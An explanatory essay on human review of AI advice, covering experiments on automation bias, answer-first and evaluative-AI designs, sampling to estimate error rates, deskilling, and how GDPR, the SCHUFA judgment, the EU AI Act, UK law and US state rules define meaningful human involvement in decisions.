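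Answering first made no difference overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the size of the last gap is uncertain, because the reported spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The result is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it lowered accuracy.

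The people who answered first had formed independent judgements, and the accuracy of those judgements did not decline significantly as the AI got worse. They then gave up enough correct answers to finish below their own unaided level in each of the last three blocks. What the researchers had told them about the AI may explain why. If a physician is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability s and their errors are independent, then when they disagree,

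probability that the AI is right = s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

Answering before seeing the AI's advice shows people when they disagree with it, but they also need to know how reliable it is now. A physician who is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time should conclude that the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. If the AI's real accuracy has dropped to 50%, it is right in only 25% of them. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less accurate, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI.

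The form of the advice may also explain why the two experiments had different results. Buçinca and colleagues used an AI that gave explanations with its suggestions, and designed cognitive forcing to make people examine those explanations. The heart-sound AI gave only a label, "normal" or "abnormal", so people who had already answered had no reasoning to examine. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Among physicians, the effect was especially strong when an LLM's explanation came first. The order may therefore matter most when the advice includes a persuasive explanation, though no single experiment here compared advice with and without one in both orders.

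Schlicker and colleagues list other limits. The AI's decline was unusually fast and always followed the same order. In the last block, the sound and its visual display came from different recordings, so that block's results can't separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a confusing display.

### A critique of the user's own answer

Software can also comment on a person's reasoning after they answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built such a system by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions. It analysed a medical case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other group answered first.

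| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The AI scored well on these cases, so a design that made clinicians follow it more closely would also have raised their scores. The higher scores therefore don't show that clinicians were better at catching mistakes.

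The group that answered first also received a less independent second opinion, because these clinicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Instructing the AI to disregard the clinician's answers did not fully prevent this. A better design would have the AI analyse the case first and hide the result until the clinician has answered.

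The critique itself may not have caused the improvement. In the earlier American trial, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores, and Everett and colleagues credit their redesign for the difference. But participants in the new trial had more experience with AI, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of clinicians who later used the AI, so part of their improvement could come from reconsidering the case. In that group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

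### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that decision support systems leave out the recommendation. He imagines two friends with good judgement: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision support resembles Bluster, and he calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI". It should reduce over-reliance because people have no recommendation to follow. It should also help people assess their own ideas, whereas an ordinary system offers little to someone who disagrees with it.

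The approach suits mined arguments especially well because an argument graph already contains reasons on both sides. For the council's street, the software could show the official the case for closure, the objection about lost trade and the reply based on the nearby trial. In the earlier example, missing the link between the objection and the reply reversed the recommendation. The same error would do less damage here because the official would still see both statements and could connect them. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes a formal version of the approach based on such graphs. It also acknowledges that extracting the arguments reliably is still the bottleneck, and that people could add misleading evidence.

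Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that evaluative AI improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations, but slightly increased under-reliance. Participants also paid more attention to the evidence on the screen than to their own background knowledge, which could be a problem if the software misses something an experienced official knows. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence.

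*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared evaluative AI with conventional explanations for people reporting illegal online content. The AI's errors reduced accuracy less with evaluative AI, but the median decision took 236 seconds, compared with 204 with conventional explanations. Evaluative AI also didn't reduce unjustified removals when the AI's errors were overbroad.

Evaluative AI makes sense only if people have time to weigh the evidence. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, so it suits the council's decision about the street much better than the first sift of 300 applications. The software can still steer people by choosing which options to include. In a medical example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), the system filters out unlikely skin conditions before it presents evidence about the rest. If it filters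 out the correct diagnosis, the doctor sees evidence only about incorrect ones.

### Direct answers and guided reasoning

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they can't show what happens after months of use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research on the longer-term effects. Formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, short trials could favour a direct-answer format because they end before its drawbacks appear.

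Guided reasoning is meant to avoid this by having the software ask questions or give hints. For example, it could ask a recruiter which essential requirement an applicant fails to meet, and where the CV shows this. MIT Media Lab cites research in which systems that asked questions supported people's reasoning better than systems that gave answers.

But talking with an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to judge for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing their judgements with an AI. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during the sessions with AI, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study had no comparison group without AI, so harder items or fading interest could also explain the decline.

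Who decides when help appears also seems to matter. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week experiment in which chess students who received AI tips only at moments chosen by the platform improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help at any time improved by 30%. Buçinca and colleagues found that an optional button was one of the designs that reduced over-reliance, but the two studies tested different things. The button in Buçinca and colleagues' study replaced automatic advice, so people could end up seeing less of it, whereas the chess students' button gave them extra help. The chess experiment also measured learning instead of the quality of individual decisions.

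### Second opinions and partial advice

In three experiments, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024, *Does More Advice Help?*) found that people who always saw a second opinion relied less on wrong AI advice but also rejected more correct advice, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. They may have asked mainly when they already had doubts, which would also save the other person's time.

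Software can also give only part of its advice. It might point a recruiter to a two-year gap in a CV without saying whether to reject the applicant. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, and call a recommendation about what to do an action signal. Other systems explain the relevant evidence but withhold the conclusion. *From Evidence to Decision* treats this as a form of cognitive forcing, since people have to draw the conclusion themselves. But partial advice can still steer people through what it includes, just as an accurate summary can.

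### How an organisation can divide the work

Changing the interface can't give people enough time to check or permission to disagree. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, therefore also call for organisational measures, such as breaks, task rotation and regular work without AI. They draw on earlier research and don't test these measures. Their paper is about AI agents, but most of the measures would apply equally to someone reviewing summaries.

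One measure that suits text particularly well is to have staff read a random sample of the originals in full before they see the software's output. This gives staff practice, and it provides the up-to-date information about reliability that the participants in the heart-sound experiment lacked. If a recruiter reads n randomly chosen applications from those the software ranked low and finds no wrongly rejected applicant, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from

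(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

Suppose the software ranks 280 of the 300 applicants below the top twenty. Reading 30 of their applications takes two and a half hours, and if the office finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, or 28 people. Reading 60 takes five hours and lowers that limit to about 14 people. The office can combine samples from several vacancies, as long as the software and the type of job stay the same.

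Reviewers also need a reason to keep paying attention. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The team used the comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer had wanted to assess them before letting them affect students.

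Faas and colleagues then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and tutors liked a feature for sharing conversations with each other. Neither change removed the tutors' doubts about whether the work mattered. The filter also makes monitoring harder, because a sample that reviewers choose for its interest can't give a fair estimate of the error rate. An office could assign part of each person's reading at random and let them choose the rest.

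The effort explanation implies that workloads should be limited. A reviewer with a target of 100 cases a day has about five minutes for each, so a ten-minute check of one case uses up the time for another. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and sharing long or high-stakes reviews among several people. They also recommend separating roles so that reviewers don't benefit from approving the output. For example, a recruiter who earns a bonus for filling posts quickly would not check the rejected applications.

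Staff who are formally allowed to reject advice must also be able to do so in practice. At the child-welfare hotline, staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with a flag, which made disagreeing harder than agreeing. An employer could instead require a short reason for both accepting and rejecting advice. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting occasional errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to score well. For instance, a target of 10% overrides would encourage staff to reject good advice whenever they were below the target.

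### Do people lose the skills they need?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As a system takes over more of a task, people practise it less and become less able to notice when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill that someone already had. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but together these decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill. By contrast, a new recruiter who has only worked from summaries may never have learned to judge a full application.

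The evidence is strongest for skills that people stop using. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research showing that airline pilots' fine motor flying skills declined with automation, and an observational study that raised concerns about doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. An observational study can't rule out every other cause of a decline, such as a change in workload or patients. The month-long news experiment, which has the limitations already described, fits the same pattern because unaided accuracy fell.

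There is less support for the broader claim that AI use weakens critical thinking. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own reports of losing focus, and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. Lower connectivity during an assisted task may only mean that the task took less effort. To show a lasting loss, researchers would need to test people's unaided critical thinking before and after months of AI use, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it. None of these studies did this for recruiters or officials who work from summaries.

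Practicing without the system is a sensible precaution because it restores the practice people lose when they use it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the advice could also help preserve diagnostic skills, even though it didn't improve decisions in their experiment. An employer could test this by giving staff a few cases without AI every six months and tracking their accuracy.

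### When extra checking makes decisions worse

If software is more accurate than the people checking it, designs that encourage disagreement can lower accuracy. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives the example of lung cancer scans, where experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA that argues that physicians who oversee AI might make some care worse.

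Whether a design such as cognitive forcing helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is a,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × gain on wrong advice − a × loss on right advice

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the gain was 19 percentage points and the implied loss was about 5 points. The table shows what would happen if these effects stayed the same with other systems.

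| AI's accuracy | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | +4.6 points |
| 75% | +1.0 point |
| 90% | −2.6 points |
| 95% | −3.8 points |

The design stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches about 79%. This figure is only illustrative, because the 5-point loss depends on a small difference in overall accuracy that could be due to chance. People may also respond differently to a system that is rarely wrong.

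The heart-sound experiment shows the same trade-off. In the first block, participants got 81% right with an AI that was 90% accurate, so the AI alone would have done about 9 points better. In the last block, they got 58% right while the AI got nothing right. If a system alternated between these two states, human review would improve average accuracy only if the system failed completely in more than about 13% of cases. Such a failure should be easier to detect from records of many cases than from one doctor's patients, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor for it centrally.

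The argument against extra checking is strongest when a question has a right answer, the software is reliably better than the reviewer, and the reviewer has no extra information. It doesn't apply to the council's decision about the street, which depends partly on values. It is weaker when reviewers know things the software doesn't, like the hotline staff who could still see the original records behind a wrong score.

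Software that is accurate on average can also do badly on one group of cases. Suppose it judges 95% of all applicants correctly but only 60% of career changers, while recruiters who read the full applications judge 80% of both groups correctly. Extra checking would probably make decisions about most applicants worse. For career changers, the office could hide the recommendation and have a recruiter read each application in full.

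## When does the law count a decision as made by a person?

Several laws give people extra protection when software alone makes an important decision about them, so whether they get that protection can depend on what the human reviewer did. Suppose a woman applies for a sickness benefit and encloses 60 pages of medical reports. Software condenses them into half a page and scores her eligibility at 31 out of 100. An official reads the half page and the score, doesn't open the reports, and rejects the application.

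When an official had the power to decide otherwise and signed the letter to an applicant, the law may count the decision as made by a person, depending on where the applicant lives. The rules below mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they would rarely apply to a council's decision to close a street, however much a summary influenced it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive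 data such as medical reports.

Read literally, Article 22 wouldn't help the applicant, because an official made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

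The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information to give her one.

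The benefit applicant would have a similar argument if an outside agency had produced her score and officials rejected nearly everyone with a low one. Her position is less clear if the authority runs the software itself, because the court's concern about a gap in protection arose from a case with three parties, and here one body both calculates the score and makes the decision. The question would then be whether the official played a real part in the decision, and the judgment contains no test for that.

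It is also hard to tell whether an official "draws strongly" on a score or merely agrees with it. Suppose officials reject 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but would have rejected 90 of them based on the full files alone. The score then changed at least five decisions, though the rejection rate alone makes it look decisive. To show that its officials judge independently, an authority would need to compare their decisions with a group of decisions made without scores.

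### Could a text summary count as a decision?

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a numerical score, but parts of its reasoning could extend to text. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour.

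A summary that lists the applicant's diagnoses and the dates of her appointments arguably evaluates nothing. One that calls her symptoms "poorly supported by the evidence" evaluates her claim, and an official who reads nothing else will probably reject it. The argument for treating the second summary as a decision is fairly strong, but the judgment doesn't settle it. Proving that officials draw strongly on summaries would also be harder, because a summary has no cutoff below which they usually refuse.

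A test that looks for evaluative language would also miss a summary that leaves out the one report confirming the applicant's condition.

*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives two contrasting examples. The first is using generative AI to summarise a meeting, which usually falls outside the rules because it is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. The second is an insurer that extracts words, phrases and sentiment from drivers' social media posts, turns them into a risk score and uses the score to set premiums. The score is profiling, and setting the premium without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. The benefit summary resembles the meeting summary in form, but its consequences are closer to those of the insurer's score.

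### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates the decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system behind it. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to enable the people overseeing them to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
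- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt or stop the system.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that people can "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. The article doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. With some exceptions, it requires two people to separately verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but it has no similar rule for benefit claims.

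*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the benefits authority sets the official's daily target. However, another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it does not specify how much time counts as support.

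None of these duties applies yet to the benefit system. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For sensitive uses such as recruitment and public benefits, they now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An authority that introduces its software in 2027, before the deadline, could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting Article 14.

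### Which text tools are high-risk?

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the act's eight sensitive areas, which include employment, essential services and benefits, asylum, and justice. A system in one of these areas can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

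The European Commission's *Essential Services* page applies these rules to examples, several of which involve text.

| What the system does | Classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags applications for a human to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay or refusal |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about an applicant | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
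| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It evaluates nothing, and the handler must review the information |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Summarises a conversation with the applicant | Exempt | The handler was present and can check the summary |

The score of 31 makes the applicant's case high-risk. If the authority removed the score and kept the summary, the system might qualify for the exemption, though officials could rely on it just as heavily.

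The exemption for medical summaries assumes that the case handler goes back to the reports, which the official in this case didn't do. The earlier evidence on interview transcripts and source links suggests that people often skip such checks. A summariser can therefore fall outside Article 14 because a person is expected to check its summaries, and the authority then has no duty under that article to help the person do so.

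These classifications could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the act with final authority.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and moved from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

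UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, explains what a reviewer should do. Its criteria can be applied to the official:

| ICO's criterion | The official in the benefit case |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | Yes, before the letter goes out |
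| Can influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it | Yes on paper, but less clearly if a rejection needs no explanation and an approval does |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Unknown |
| Takes into account the relevant data and factors | Probably not, having read none of the reports |

By these criteria, the rejection was probably an automated decision. The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. If the official opens the reports for one application in ten, the other nine decisions lack meaningful human involvement. By contrast, a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved, even though software flagged the employee.

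An automated decision can still be lawful, but the authority must tell the applicant about it and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because the decision used medical data, it would also need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or contract.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and in November Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described it as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's general position has been consistent, though. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* notes that the ICO repeated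 in November that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

### State rules in the US

In the United States, states set many of their own rules for government software. New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally came close to the UK's test. It restricted state agencies' use of automated systems for decisions on matters such as public benefits, and required "meaningful human review" by trained people with the authority to change the result. An amendment in 2025 shifted the act's focus to a public inventory of AI systems and the disclosure of automated hiring tools. The applicant can learn from an inventory that the software exists, but listing the software doesn't require an official to read her medical reports.

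California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who reads only a summary and a score would probably fail the second requirement. Businesses must follow the regulations' rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Because the regulations cover businesses, they could protect a job applicant but not someone who applies to a state agency for benefits.

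### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green objects to relying on such rules at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight makes matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that an official has the last word, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

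Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the justification.

The experiments described earlier support the first part of his argument, with some qualification. Like the staff at the child-welfare hotline, reviewers can add context that the software lacks if they have access to it and time to use it.

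Human review also has purposes other than catching errors. An applicant can explain her circumstances to a person, and a named official can be required to give reasons that a tribunal can examine. These are good grounds for keeping human review even where it doesn't improve average accuracy, but they provide less support for trusting the system, because an official who has read only the summary can't give independent reasons.

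Appeals also correct only the errors that people challenge. If an authority wrongly rejects 50 applicants and 10 of them appeal, 40 wrong decisions remain even if every appeal succeeds. Those who don't appeal may include people who are too ill to do so, or who never learn that the software left out a report. A right of appeal therefore helps the individual, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to adopting a system whose oversight nobody has tested.

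### What records would show real review?

The ICO says that organisations should keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision. A signature or a ticked box proves little. For the benefit case, useful records would include:

- the summary and score exactly as the official saw them
- which reports the official opened before deciding, and for how long
- the official's reasons, with references to passages in the reports
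- any correction to the summary, and whether it changed the decision
- the official's caseload that day, and whether rejecting the advice needed extra approval.

A tribunal could use these records to establish that the official never opened the reports. It couldn't use them to establish that review works, because an official can keep a report open for ten minutes and still miss the sentence that contradicts the summary. To find out how often this happens, the authority would have to test its officials on cases with known errors, as in the assessment described earlier.

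| Rule | Evidence it requires | Evidence that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with data protection principles, including accuracy | No specific test |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Technical documentation, and automatic logs kept for at least six months | Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no test of reviewers |
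| UK rules and draft guidance | A record of human involvement, and regular bias testing in recruitment | No specific test |
| New York's amended act | A public inventory and disclosures | None |
| Green's proposal | A public justification before adoption | Required |

Mondaq reports that the ICO expects recruiters to conduct monthly bias reviews. These come closest to testing outcomes. They could reveal that a system and its human reviewers together reject too many applicants from one group, but not whether the human reviewers corrected any of the system's mistakes or simply approved them.
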